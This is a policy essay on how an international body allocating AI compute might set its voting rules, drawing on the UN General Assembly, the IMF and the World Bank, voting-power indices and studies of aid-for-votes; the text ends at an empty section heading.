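# Voting and representation rules for an international body that allocates AI compute

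## What the body would decide, and how voting power is measured

An international body for AI compute would let states jointly decide who may use compute, and how much. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run AI models. No worldwide body does this today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of technical ways to enforce such schemes, describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. But states have voted for some eighty years on who gets loans, contracts and shares in joint projects, and their voting rules are the obvious precedents for a compute body.

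The argument for pooling compute is mostly about cost. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that on current cost trends only the richest companies and states will be able to afford to train the most capable models. He suggests that the United States and its allies train them together. Poorer countries face the same problem at a smaller scale. In October 2026 Nigeria proposed that African countries combine their computing resources for AI work too large for any of them alone (Whitehead, 2026, *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa’s Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*). Public pools already exist. One example is EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, which has offered its machines for AI training since a 2024 change to its rules (*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

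A cap addresses a different worry, that AI is advancing too fast for anyone to make it safe. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) followed that appeal with proposals for domestic regulation. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of compute that companies spend on making models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year.

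If compute is pooled or capped, there will be more projects than it can run, and someone will have to choose among them. Governments are already arguing over who should choose. Developing nations want a larger part in writing the rules for AI, according to a September 2026 Reuters report, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026).

### Three kinds of decision

The body would set some general rules of access: who may apply, on what criteria, and how large a cap is. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) suggests scientific quality, public missions, language resources and experiments by smaller firms as criteria for sharing out public compute. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends tiers of access that favour uses in the public interest, with published eligibility criteria and independent review. Larsen and Dean's cap is also a general rule, because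 a company under it would not need approval for each experiment.

An allocation decision determines whether a particular project may use a given amount of compute. General rules can limit which projects need such a decision, as in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty measures a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the run performs. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval from member states' authorities for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow smaller runs without approval. These rules settle most cases in advance, so only projects in the middle range need to be judged individually. Whoever can change the thresholds can change the outcome for many projects without voting on any of them.

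Finally, the members may change the body's own rules, such as the number of votes each holds or the majority a decision needs. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review, found that the strictest requirements usually apply to such amendments and to matters of money and security. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), for instance, amendments need 85 percent of the votes. A high threshold protects small members from having the terms changed after they join, but it also preserves any advantage the founders wrote in. A state that got half the votes for supplying half the chips at the start could keep those votes long after its share of the chips had fallen.

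### Steering, and what happens when nobody decides

Steering is the ability of a member or bloc to get projects it favours approved or projects it opposes refused. A state with enough votes to pass a project alone can do both. More often, a great power can block projects alone but not pass them. It then has a veto, whether the founding treaty grants one by name or the required majority can't be reached without that state's votes. A state with only a veto can keep a rival's project off the machines, but it has to bargain with other members to get its own approved.

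Control over what comes to a vote is a separate power, and even people with no votes can hold it, such as the permanent staff who prepare proposals (the secretariat). Suppose three members with one vote each have compute for only one of three projects: a climate model, a protein model and a language model. The first member ranks them climate, protein, language. The second ranks them protein, language, climate, and the third ranks them language, climate, protein. Two members then prefer climate to protein, two prefer protein to language, and two prefer language to climate. If the chair puts climate against protein and then the winner against language, language wins. If the chair starts with protein against language, climate wins, and if the chair starts with language against climate, protein wins. The project that enters last always wins, even though the members' preferences and voting weights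 stay the same.

The voting rule can matter even in international organizations that seldom vote, as many do. Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, argues that states bargain in "the shadow of the vote", each knowing roughly how a vote would go. She cites the start of the Uruguay Round of trade talks, when five developing countries and middle powers withheld their consent. The United States, Japan and the European Community could have called a vote under the one-state, one-vote rule of the time, but they would probably have lost, and they renegotiated the terms instead.

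A veto's value depends largely on the default outcome, which is what happens to the compute or the project if the body reaches no decision. For example, a veto holder might demand 600 hours from a pool of 1,000 when the other members offer 400. If undecided hours stay idle, a refusal loses the others the 600 hours they expected to keep, which gives them a reason to concede. The veto holder also loses the 400 it was offered, so the threat is most credible from a state with plenty of chips at home. If a formula instead distributes undecided hours and gives the veto holder 400, it gets the same amount by refusing as by accepting, so the veto gives it no bargaining power. If the formula gave it 500, it would have no reason to accept less than 500. Members would then fight over the formula, which is a general rule and may need a different majority.

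A state that only wants to stop a rival benefits even more from idle compute, because the rival's project can't run. Under a formula, the rival can run the disputed project on its own share, unless the rules forbid that use. With a cap, a veto can block projects or protect them, depending on what happens when the body fails to decide. In the draft treaty's middle band, a run must wait for approval, so a failure to decide blocks it. If a body instead let projects go ahead unless members voted to object, a state could use its veto to defeat any objection to its own project.

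### Voting weight and voting power

Voting weight is the share of all votes that a member holds. Voting power is how often its vote changes the result, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a body has three members, A with 50 votes, B with 49 and C with 1, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. The coalitions (sets of members who vote yes) that can pass it are A and B, A and C, and all three. B's vote changes the result only when A votes yes and C votes no, and C's only when A votes yes and B votes no, so B and C have equal voting power even though B has 49 times the weight.

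| Coalition | Votes | Result | Members whose exit would make it lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | loses | |
| B | 49 | loses | |
| C | 1 | loses | |
| A and B | 99 | wins | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | wins | A, C |
| B and C | 50 | loses | |
| A, B and C | 100 | wins | A |

The Banzhaf index is calculated by counting each member's appearances in the last column. Rushdi and Rushdi (2023), in *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems*, define a member's total Banzhaf power as the number of winning coalitions that would become losing ones if that member left. A has three of these, B has one and C has one. Dividing each by the total of five gives shares of 60, 20 and 20 percent. A can block any proposal but needs B or C to pass one. B holds 49 times as many votes as C but has the same voting power, because each can only supply the votes that A lacks.

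Small changes in the threshold can overturn these results. If the body required 52 votes, A and C could no longer win together, and every winning coalition would need both A and B. B would gain a veto, C's vote would never affect the outcome, and the Banzhaf shares would be 50, 50 and 0 percent. Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, found the same sensitivity when he calculated voting power for the IMF's 188 members.

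At a threshold of 50 votes, A could pass any proposal alone but could no longer block one alone, since B and C reach 50 without it. Yet the index values are still 60, 20 and 20, because the index measures how often a member makes the difference, not whether it does so by passing projects or by blocking them. That distinction also matters for steering. Few bodies would adopt a threshold of 50, because A on one side and B with C on the other could both win. Rushdi and Rushdi advise a threshold above half for this reason.

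The index also assumes that every coalition is equally likely. As Rushdi and Rushdi note, this requires members to vote independently of one another, as if each tossed a coin. States do not vote this way, and their alliances and rivalries can shift power even when the votes and the threshold stay the same. If B and C are allies and always vote together, A needs the pair and the pair needs A, so power splits evenly between them instead of 60 to 40. If A and B are rivals and never agree, only A and C together can win, so B's 49 votes change nothing and A needs C's single vote. If A and C have a lasting alliance, they can pass whatever they like.

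The assumption that members vote by coin toss distorts the results most at high thresholds. Kurz counted the winning coalitions among the IMF's members for decisions that need 85 percent of the votes. His count amounts to about one in 87,000 of the 2^188 possible coalitions, so members who voted by coin toss would almost never pass anything. When a coalition does win, nearly every large member is critical to it, and Kurz found almost no difference in Banzhaf power between the United States and Japan, although only the United States can block such a decision alone. The main rival measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, does show a difference between them. It is calculated by taking every order in which members could join a coalition one at a time and counting how often each member is the one who makes it a winning coalition. For the body with 50, 49 and 1 votes, at a threshold of 51, it gives the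 members about 67, 17 and 17 percent of the power.

The Banzhaf index can still be useful. A compute body might outlast several sets of alliances, so its founders would have reason to ask how a rule distributes voting power before they know which states will be allies. But for a particular vote among particular states, the calculation has to include their alliances from the start.

### The basic rules

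*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) surveys the main voting systems and finds all of them controversial. It attributes this less to great powers than to the difficulty of designing a rule that allows efficient decisions and also protects members from decisions that harm them. A higher voting threshold makes a state less likely to be outvoted but slows decisions.

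The standard source on the voting rules states have chosen is the data set in Blake and Payton's *Balancing design objectives* (2015), which covers 266 intergovernmental organizations. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans trimmed and extended it in *Insuring the weak* to cover organizations founded from 1944 to 2014. Of the 264 organizations in their table, 122 (46 percent) began with majority voting as their main rule, 94 (36 percent) with unanimity and 48 (18 percent) with weighted votes. Many organizations use other rules for particular bodies or subjects.

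One vote per state is therefore the usual arrangement, used by about four organizations in five, counting both those that decide by majority and those that require unanimity. Unanimity is the older form. Forethought's overview traces majority voting to the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, whose limited tasks made governments readier to give up their vetoes. Both forms treat all members alike, so every member has the same Banzhaf share. But any one state can stop a project under unanimity, while under a simple majority a bloc with more than half the members can approve one over the objections of the rest, including those who supplied the chips. The standing complaint about one vote per state is that it gives people in small countries more voting power than people in large ones. According to Lockwood Payton, Carlos Romulo, the Philippine delegate at the conference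 that founded the United Nations, calculated that it gave one Icelander the voting power of 1,120 Americans. Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, a former head of UNESCO, replied to such arguments that states cast the votes, and that states are equal in law.

Weighted votes are common where an organization depends on what a few members bring to it. Development banks weight votes by financial contribution, and commodity organizations by exports and imports. A compute body could weight them by money, chips or electricity supplied, and each would favour different states. The argument for such weights is that those who pay more should have more control. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026) counters that citizens of national democracies pay taxes according to their means and still vote as equals. States with few votes can also protect themselves by leaving. Daßler and colleagues found a withdrawal clause in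 the founding documents of 37 of the 48 organizations with weighted votes, compared with 39 of the 94 that decide by unanimity, and they interpret these clauses as insurance for states that cannot block decisions. In a compute pool, the threat to withdraw would be most effective from a member with many of the shared machines on its territory, and such a member is unlikely to be a weak state.

A named veto gives one or more listed states the right to block decisions, as the five permanent members can in the UN Security Council. The three-way classification in the data set has no separate class for it, so there is no comparable percentage. Rushdi and Rushdi point out that adding vetoes to a weighted system gives another weighted system with different weights and a different threshold. If A, B and C have one vote each, a decision needs two votes, and A holds a veto, the winning coalitions are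 A with B, A with C, and all three together, as they were with 50, 49 and 1 votes and a threshold of 51. But a state that blocks by weight can lose that power when the members revise their shares, while a state named in the treaty keeps its veto until the treaty changes, and may be able to veto that change as well.

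## The UN General Assembly: one vote per state

The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote. Article 18 of the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority on "important questions", which include the budget, the admission and expulsion of members, and recommendations on peace and security. Other questions need only a simple majority. Both majorities are calculated from the members "present and voting", so states that abstain or are absent are not counted.

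Most Assembly resolutions are non-binding recommendations. The main exception is the UN's budget, which the Assembly approves and divides among the members under Article 17. Members must pay their shares. This power is the Assembly's closest parallel to allocating compute, because a majority of states decides how to use resources that come mostly from a few of them. The powers that designed the UN probably did not expect equal votes to constrain them much, since the Assembly would mostly make recommendations. *General Assembly Reforms to Strengthen Its Effectiveness*, a book chapter on UN reform, attributes the equal-vote rule partly to their wish for an organization that would not challenge their national prerogatives.

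### How small a majority can be

The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets each member's share of the regular budget for 2025 to 2027. The United States pays 22 percent, the maximum, and China pays 20.004 percent. Twenty-eight states pay the minimum of 0.001 percent. The table adds up the shares from the smallest payer upwards, first for a vote by all 193 members and then for one with 119 yes and no votes in total, as in the Assembly's February 2026 vote on an AI panel.

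| Members voting | Smallest simple majority | Smallest two-thirds majority | Smallest group that can block a two-thirds decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 | 97 states, paying 0.469% | 129 states, paying 1.729% | 65 states, paying 0.165% |
| 119 | 60 states, paying 0.136% | 80 states, paying 0.282% | 40 states, paying 0.054% |

If every state votes, 129 states could pass a budget over the objections of the 64 that pay more than 98 percent of it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, has long objected to this. Schaefer (2012), in *The Window of Opportunity to Overhaul the U.N. Scale of Assessments*, put the combined share paid by states that could pass a budget at just under 1.3 percent, and Schaefer (2019), in *The U.S. Must Increase Diplomatic Pressure to Change the United Nations Scale*, put it at 1.633 percent. That share has risen a little since.

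One vote per state also gives states voting power out of proportion to their populations. In *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?*, which apparently dates from when the UN had 192 members, the UNPA Campaign calculated that the 128 least populous states held two thirds of the votes with about 8.4 percent of the world's people. The ten most populous held about 5.2 percent of the votes. According to World Federalist Movement – Canada's *Binding UNGA Decisions Without Charter Amendment* (2017), the 65 least populous states have about 1 percent of the world's population and could block any decision that requires a two-thirds majority. A compute body with the same rule could therefore approve a project opposed by states with about 90 percent of the world's people, or reject one supported by states with about 99 percent.

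### How a bloc forms

These are extreme cases. The 129 smallest payers include Monaco, North Korea, Iceland and Bangladesh, which have little in common except that they contribute little. States usually form a bloc because they want similar things, but they can also form one by trading votes. Suppose 97 states each want compute to train a language model in their own national language, and none of them cares about the others' models. Without a deal, each project would have one supporter. If the 97 agree to vote for all of one another's projects, every project passes even if the other 96 members vote against it.

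A promise like that has to hold over many votes, so the members need to agree on positions beforehand and notice who votes differently. How they agree can shift power again. If the 97 choose their position by internal majority and then all vote for it, 49 states, a quarter of the membership, decide every question for all 193. The 96 states outside the bloc can still vote but have no voting power, because their votes cannot change a result.

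Decolonization created a large voting bloc in the UN, which had 4 African members in 1945 and 42 by 1969, according to *General Assembly Reforms to Strengthen Its Effectiveness*. In the 1960s and 1970s, developing countries pushed for formal bloc voting and opposed weighted votes. Forethought identifies the UN Conference on Trade and Development, founded in 1964, as the first organization with formal political blocs. The developing countries at that conference created the Group of 77, which now lists 134 members. The list includes Palestine, which has no vote in the Assembly, and China, which calls itself a partner of the group, not a member. Without those two, the group has about 132 votes, three more than a two-thirds majority requires when every state votes.

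On paper, then, the group can pass anything without the United States, Japan or any EU member. But it falls short if four members defect, and keeping 132 governments together is difficult, as the 2026 vote on AI illustrates.

### The vote on the AI panel

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which will write an annual report on the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Assembly often makes appointments without a vote, and it appointed two inspectors this way at the same meeting, one of them American, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), a UN press summary, gives the result as 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions. Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.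 The other 72 members did not vote.

American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes along with Russia, China and many developing countries, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United States was far short of the votes it needed to block the panel's appointment. Even if the appointment had required a two-thirds majority, opponents would have needed 59 no votes to defeat the 117 yes votes.

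The majority's win was modest, though. The panel can assess evidence and report on it, but it can't order a state to stop a training run or hand over chips. Lauren Lovelace, the American representative, said her country would "not cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The United States lost the vote but kept control of its own computers. In a compute body with binding powers, the result of the vote would have conflicted with that control.

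The Group of 77 was less united than the result suggests. Uruguay, speaking for the group and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Yet two of the group's members, Paraguay and Tunisia, did not vote yes. Only 117 states did, so at least 15 of the group's roughly 132 voting members did not, and the true number must be much higher because many of the 117 were rich countries. Most of these members cast no vote, which did the bloc no harm here but could have lost it a close vote.

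Ukraine abstained for a different reason. It supported the panel but objected to one of the 40 experts, a Russian. The important choices had been made before the vote, when three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates and the Secretary-General recommended 40. The Assembly then voted on the list as a whole. If a compute body's secretariat bundled 40 projects into one proposal, its members would face the same choice. A state could vote against a rival's project only by also voting against the other 39, some of which it might badly want.

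### Buying votes

A great power with one vote can still steer decisions by persuading other states to vote its way, and it may pay them to do so. Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2006), in *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, tested whether the United States does this, using data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002. They measured how often each country matched the United States in voting yes, voting no, abstaining or being absent. They compared this with the aid the country received, controlling for how democratic and powerful it was.

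Such a comparison can be misleading, because the United States may give aid to countries that already agree with it. Earlier research had found that the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden ignored UN voting when they gave aid, so Dreher and colleagues used those countries' aid to isolate the part of American aid that was not a reward for votes. With this correction, a ten-percentage-point increase in American programme aid, which is aid not tied to a particular project, raised agreement with the United States by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one extra point on a seven-point democracy scale raised it by 0.008. General budget support, which a government can spend much as it likes, mattered most, and project aid had no clear effect.

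For budget support and for grants that recipients could spend outside the United States, the effect was more than twice as large on votes that the State Department considered important. The study found no similar pattern for the other G7 countries. The size of the effect is uncertain because the four countries' aid was a poor predictor of American aid, and earlier studies disagreed about whether there was any effect. Still, governments plausibly give up more for money they control. If so, a state with spare chips would win more votes by offering chip hours that recipients could use freely than by offering to run particular projects for them.

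A sponsor may be able to pass a proposal by persuading opponents to miss the vote. Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal passes when it has at least twice as many yes votes as no votes, so each opponent who stays away helps the sponsor as much as two additional yes votes. Staying away also attracts less attention than changing sides.

The International Whaling Commission offers clearer evidence, because it deals with one issue and its main donors have taken fixed sides. It gives each member one vote. Japan leads the states that favour whaling, and the United States, Britain and France have opposed it since 1982. *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations* (Dippel, 2015) uses votes from 1991 to 2006 to compare how aid from the two sides changed when a poorer country joined the pro-whaling bloc. One year after the country joined, Japanese aid rose by about $9 per person. It rose by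 another $9 the following year and then stayed at that level. Aid from the three anti-whaling donors fell by about $19 per person. However, this aid had started falling before the switch, so some countries may have turned to Japan because their other donors were already cutting back.

Japan's aid increased only after countries had joined, as it would if the aid were a reward. Japan and Dominica, one of the recipients, both denied any such deal. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Money, influence and the future of the world's whales*, a spokesman for the Japanese delegation pointed out that Japan helped more than 150 countries and most of them had not come to the commission to support it. That is a fair reply to the claim that all Japanese aid buys votes, but it doesn't explain why aid rose when a country changed sides. A Japanese fisheries official was more candid on Australian television,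 saying that Japan lacked military power, so its means were diplomacy and development aid, according to the news agency IPS.

An earlier study by Jonathan Strand and John Tuman had also linked Japanese aid to whaling votes. Dippel repeated the analysis in a 2009 version of the study, and the results disappeared when he allowed for lasting differences between recipient countries. He also criticized the study for leaving out countries that were not already members and for examining only Japanese aid, without comparing it to aid from opposing donors.

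Recruiting new members was a large part of what happened. Any state can join the whaling commission for a modest fee, and its membership grew from 40 in 1991 to 70 in 2006. Landlocked Mali and Mongolia joined and voted with Japan. By 2005 the pro-whaling bloc included 25 aid-receiving countries, about 65 percent of the aid recipients in the commission. New members could likewise change a compute body's decisions even if no existing member changed its position, so the rule for admitting members would matter as much as the majority needed to approve a project.

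At $18 per person, aid to a country of 100,000 people comes to $1.8 million a year. Under equal votes, that country's vote counts as much as India's. A government that wants a large training run approved, or a rival's run refused, could pay dozens of such countries for less than the chips would cost.

### What large payers do when they lose

Large contributors can also withhold payment. In 1985, when the United States was responsible for 25 percent of the UN's regular budget, Congress passed the Kassebaum–Solomon amendment. It capped US payments at 20 percent of the budget of the UN and of each specialized agency until the organization gave members votes on budgetary matters in proportion to their contributions.

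The Assembly refused to weight its votes. But in December 1986 it agreed that the committee that reviews the budget in advance should decide by consensus, and that the full Assembly should seek the broadest possible agreement. The two-thirds rule stayed in the Charter, but large contributors could now hold up a budget before it reached a vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*, votes on the budget have since become rare. The Assembly still sometimes votes on related matters, and it adopted the current scale of contributions by 157 to 5, with 2 abstentions.

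Withholding contributions has worked for the United States more than once, but not always. Schaefer credits withholding and intense diplomacy for the Assembly's decision in 2001 to lower the maximum contribution to 22 percent. Congress also tried to limit the American share of peacekeeping costs to 25 percent, but the UN never accepted that figure and now charges 26.15 percent. That difference alone had created more than $1 billion of debt before the United States stopped paying its UN contributions altogether in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026). The Better World Campaign, an American group that supports UN funding, put the unpaid contributions at nearly $2.2 billion.

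The Charter's penalty for not paying is weak against a large contributor. Under Article 19, a member loses its vote once it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two full years. Togo, whose share of the budget is 0.002 percent, had to pay off some of its debt in early 2026 to get back below that limit. The United States has a share 11,000 times as large, but it would also lose only one vote. Losing that vote would matter little to a state that expects to be in the minority anyway.

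In 1985 the Swedish prime minister, Olof Palme, proposed that no country should pay more than 10 percent of the UN budget. The United States opposed the idea because it feared losing influence, the former UN official Kul Gautam told IPS. That opposition is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the United States pays too much. A government that pays a large share can threaten to withhold it, and that threat may be worth more to the government than the money it would save by paying a smaller share.

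Schaefer would instead give payers a formal say by requiring a budget to win the support of two thirds of the members and also of members that pay two thirds of the contributions. The Seabed Authority and the Global Environment Facility have similar double majorities. On current shares, the United States and China could block any budget together, but not alone. The more familiar alternative is to weight every vote by contribution, as the IMF and the World Bank do.

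### The case for equal votes

Defenders of the Assembly's rule appeal to the legal equality of states. They argue that a treaty binds small and large states equally, so each should have the same say in what the treaty body does. On this view, a financial contribution is a duty of membership and gives no right to govern. The Assembly reflects the same idea by apportioning costs broadly by capacity to pay, so a poor state that pays very little may still be paying what it can afford.

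The bargain is also less one-sided than the totals suggest. Schaefer complains that about two thirds of members pay less than their share of world income, but the 22 percent maximum gives the United States a discount too. Under the formula he describes, other members make up the difference.

If an international cap on compute binds every state, sovereign equality gives each a claim to help set it, including states with hardly any chips. Uruguay made a similar argument on behalf of the Group of 77 and China when it called for developing countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance. Sovereign equality gives states a weaker claim to decide what runs on another state's machines, because that right has to come from an agreement to pool them, and the owner can refuse to sign.

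### If one or two states own most of the chips

Suppose one state supplies 700 of the 1,000 compute hours in a shared pool, and a majority with equal votes gives it 300 hours and the other members 700. If the state leaves and takes its machines, it has 700 hours again and the others have 300. A majority that anticipates this will offer the state at least 700 hours, unless membership brings it some other benefit. The equal votes then decide only how to divide the hours the state is willing to leave in the pool. The state might be outvoted repeatedly and still receive most of what it wanted.

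Palme's remedy would not help much here. Suppose one state owned 70 of every 100 chips and could supply no more than 10 percent of the pool. Even if every other state contributed all its chips, that state could add only about 3, and the pool would hold about 33 of the 100. The UN could spread a budget more evenly because many countries have money, but countries without chips can't contribute them.

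Equal votes would matter more if a state could not easily withdraw the chips it contributed. The founders could place the machines in several countries, or require members to leave their chips in the pool for some years after quitting. But a great power would have to accept those terms in advance, knowing that it might lose every later vote. It might accept them if the pool could run jobs too large for its own machines, or if other members had electricity or data it needed.

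If two rival states own the chips, the other states gain some room to bargain. They can approve one owner's projects and refuse the other's, so each owner has a reason to offer them aid or free compute hours. A bloc of states without chips could then decide which great power's project went ahead, as long as the outvoted power preferred to stay in the body.

A cap gives each owner a reason to stay and accept decisions it dislikes, because an owner that leaves also frees its rival from the limit. But if the majority sets a cap that both owners consider far too low, they can leave together, and the cap would then cover very little of the world's compute.

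## The IMF and the World Bank: votes weighted by economic size and contribution

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble, and the World Bank pays for development projects. Both give more votes to members with a larger financial stake. In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, states that together pay less than 2 percent of the UN budget can pass it over everyone else's objections. At the IMF, the nine members with the most votes could together outvote the other 182.

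The founders gave larger contributors more votes, but not in full proportion to their money. When the IMF began operations in 1947, the United States supplied about 60 percent of the funds but accepted about 30 percent of the votes. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, in *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, quote the chief American negotiator, Harry Dexter White, who warned that strictly proportional votes would give one or two powers "control over the Fund". White doubted that many other countries would join on those terms.

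### From economic data to votes

Each IMF member has a quota, which determines how much money it must provide, how much it can normally borrow and most of its votes. The IMF measures quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit whose value depends on five major currencies.

A formula provides the starting point. It takes a member's percentage share of the world total for four quantities, with weights that Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, lists as 50 percent for GDP, 30 for openness, 15 for variability and 5 for reserves:

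calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

GDP is weighted 60 percent at market exchange rates and 40 percent at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries. Openness is the sum of a country's payments to and receipts from the rest of the world. Variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are its foreign currency and gold. A country with 18 percent of world GDP, 10 percent of openness, 8 percent of variability and 30 percent of reserves would score 14.7 before the exponent is applied. The exponent slightly narrows the gap between large and small members. If one member scores 1,000 times as high as another, its calculated share is only about 708 times as large. The IMF then rescales the shares to add up to 100 percent.

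Members don't have to follow the formula when they negotiate the actual quotas, and they have been slow to change them. China's share of world GDP rose from 3.6 percent in 2000 to 17.7 percent in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), but China has only 6.08 percent of the IMF's votes. No other member has so large a gap between its GDP share and vote share.

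IMF members agree on quotas, which determine most of their votes. Each SDR 100,000 of quota carries one vote. The IMF lists the American quota as SDR 82,994.2 million, which gives the United States 829,942 votes. Every member also receives the same number of basic votes, which together make up 5.502 percent of the total. With 191 members, that comes to about 1,452 each. The United States therefore has about 831,400 of roughly 5.04 million votes, or 16.49 percent. Japan has 6.14 percent.

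Basic votes matter most to the smallest members. The Pacific island state of Nauru has 1,480 votes, and all but about 28 of them are basic votes. These make its share of the total about 50 times what it would be on quota alone, but that share is still only 0.03 percent, and the United States has about 560 times as many votes. Basic votes reduce the United States' share by just under one percentage point.

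The World Bank bases votes on shares instead of a quota formula. In its main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, a member gets one vote for each share of capital it holds. Basic votes make up 5.55 percent of the total, according to the World Bank's *EDS15 IBRD Voting Power*. In March 2026 the United States held 16.97 percent of the capital and 466,315 votes, or 16.05 percent of the total. Japan and China had the next largest shares.

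### Reviews that move few votes

The IMF has to review its quotas every five years. In December 2023 its Board of Governors, on which every member has a seat, completed the 16th review by approving a 50 percent increase in every member's quota, so no member would gain or lose voting weight. Tran (2024), in *Understanding the debate over IMF quota reform*, expected the increase to take effect in November 2024, once members with 85 percent of the votes had ratified it.

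That did not happen, because the United States had not given its consent. In April 2026 the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, still hoped that Congress would approve the increase that year (Reuters, *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower*, 2026). The IMF still listed the old American quota in October. That month the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the IMF had sufficient resources (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026). Because the old quotas stayed in force by default, the United States could hold up the increase without voting against it.

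The harder question of moving votes from some members to others is left to the 17th review. In *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*, Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques want members to change the quota formula first. The World Bank has also struggled to redistribute votes. Vestergaarde and Wade interviewed more than a dozen of its staff and directors about attempts since 2008 to realign shareholdings. They conclude that China, India and Indonesia remain markedly underrepresented for the size of their economies, despite repeated promises to fix the mismatch.

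China's dissatisfaction with its share helped motivate it to create the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016. China has 26.4 percent of the votes there, and the United States is not a member. If a compute body froze its founding weights, a state whose chip supply had grown much faster than its vote would likewise have good reason to start a rival pool.

### Why 16.5 percent blocks an amendment but not a loan

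Most IMF decisions, including individual loans, need a simple majority of the votes cast. Some financial decisions need 70 percent of all votes, and changes to quotas or to the founding treaty need 85 percent. The World Bank also requires 85 percent to amend its founding treaty, along with 75 percent to increase its capital, according to Forethought. With current IMF weights, and with every member voting, the United States would need these allies to block a decision:

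| Decision | Votes needed to pass | What the United States needs to block it |
|---|---|---|
| A loan | More than 50% | Members with about 33.5% of the votes |
| Some financial decisions | 70% | Members with just over 13.5%, such as Japan, Germany and France |
| Quotas and treaty amendments | 85% | No one |

The United States can veto an amendment only because amendments require 85 percent of the votes and the other 190 members together hold 83.51 percent. Those members can easily pass a loan without American support. The treaty does not name the United States as a veto holder, but the effect is much the same, since removing the 85 percent rule would itself require an amendment.

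No other state can block an amendment alone, but several groups could. Japan, China and Germany together hold 17.53 percent of the votes. Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium hold 15.42 percent, just over the 15 percent needed to block. China, India, Russia and Brazil fall short at 13.52 percent, but would pass 15 percent with Indonesia and Iran. An 85 percent threshold therefore makes the existing distribution of votes hard for almost any member or group to change.

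The veto also makes it harder to give China more votes. If the members raised China's share of the votes to 17.7 percent, matching its share of world GDP, and left all other quotas alone, the American share would fall to about 14.5 percent and the United States would lose its veto. It could use the veto to block such a change. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States has let its share decline over the decades, which made room for new members and reduced its financial commitment, but has kept it high enough to preserve the veto.

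### One director for many states

The governors usually meet once a year, so they leave loans and other daily business to an Executive Board, which has 25 directors at each institution. The IMF's board meets several times a week. The largest shareholders each have their own director, and most other states share one in groups called constituencies. The director must cast all of a constituency's votes together, even if its members disagree.

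At the World Bank, for example, India's director also represents Bangladesh, Bhutan and Sri Lanka. If Bangladesh opposed a loan that the director supported, Bangladesh's votes would still count in favour of it. India would be hard to overrule inside such a group because, on IMF weights, it has about 11 times as many votes as Bangladesh and 80 times as many as Bhutan. In 2017 a single IMF director cast the votes of Belgium, Israel, Armenia, Bulgaria and several other states, according to the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017).

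Nordquist and Christoph (2024) point out in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions* that poorer countries usually sit in a constituency represented by a high-income country or by the constituency's most powerful member. They also find that low-income and lower-middle-income countries have more votes than their share of nominal world GDP would justify. Even so, a poor state can have little say over how its director uses its votes.

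Constituencies can also magnify the influence of the states that lead them. Petróczy cites Dennis Leech and Robert Leech, who criticized the system for giving too much influence to small European countries such as Belgium and the Netherlands. In a compute body, a middle-sized state could gain far more influence by leading a constituency than by buying more chips, especially if the other members had no other constituency to join.

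The directors rarely hold formal votes. An IMF rule directs the chair to "ascertain the sense of the meeting" instead. The chair keeps an informal tally of the voting power of the directors who speak for and against a proposal, and declares a consensus once the required majority supports it. A 2009 commission on World Bank governance described the same practice there and concluded that the distribution of votes was still central to decisions. Because consensus does not require unanimity, a small constituency that objects has little power to hold up a loan.

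### What the power indices show

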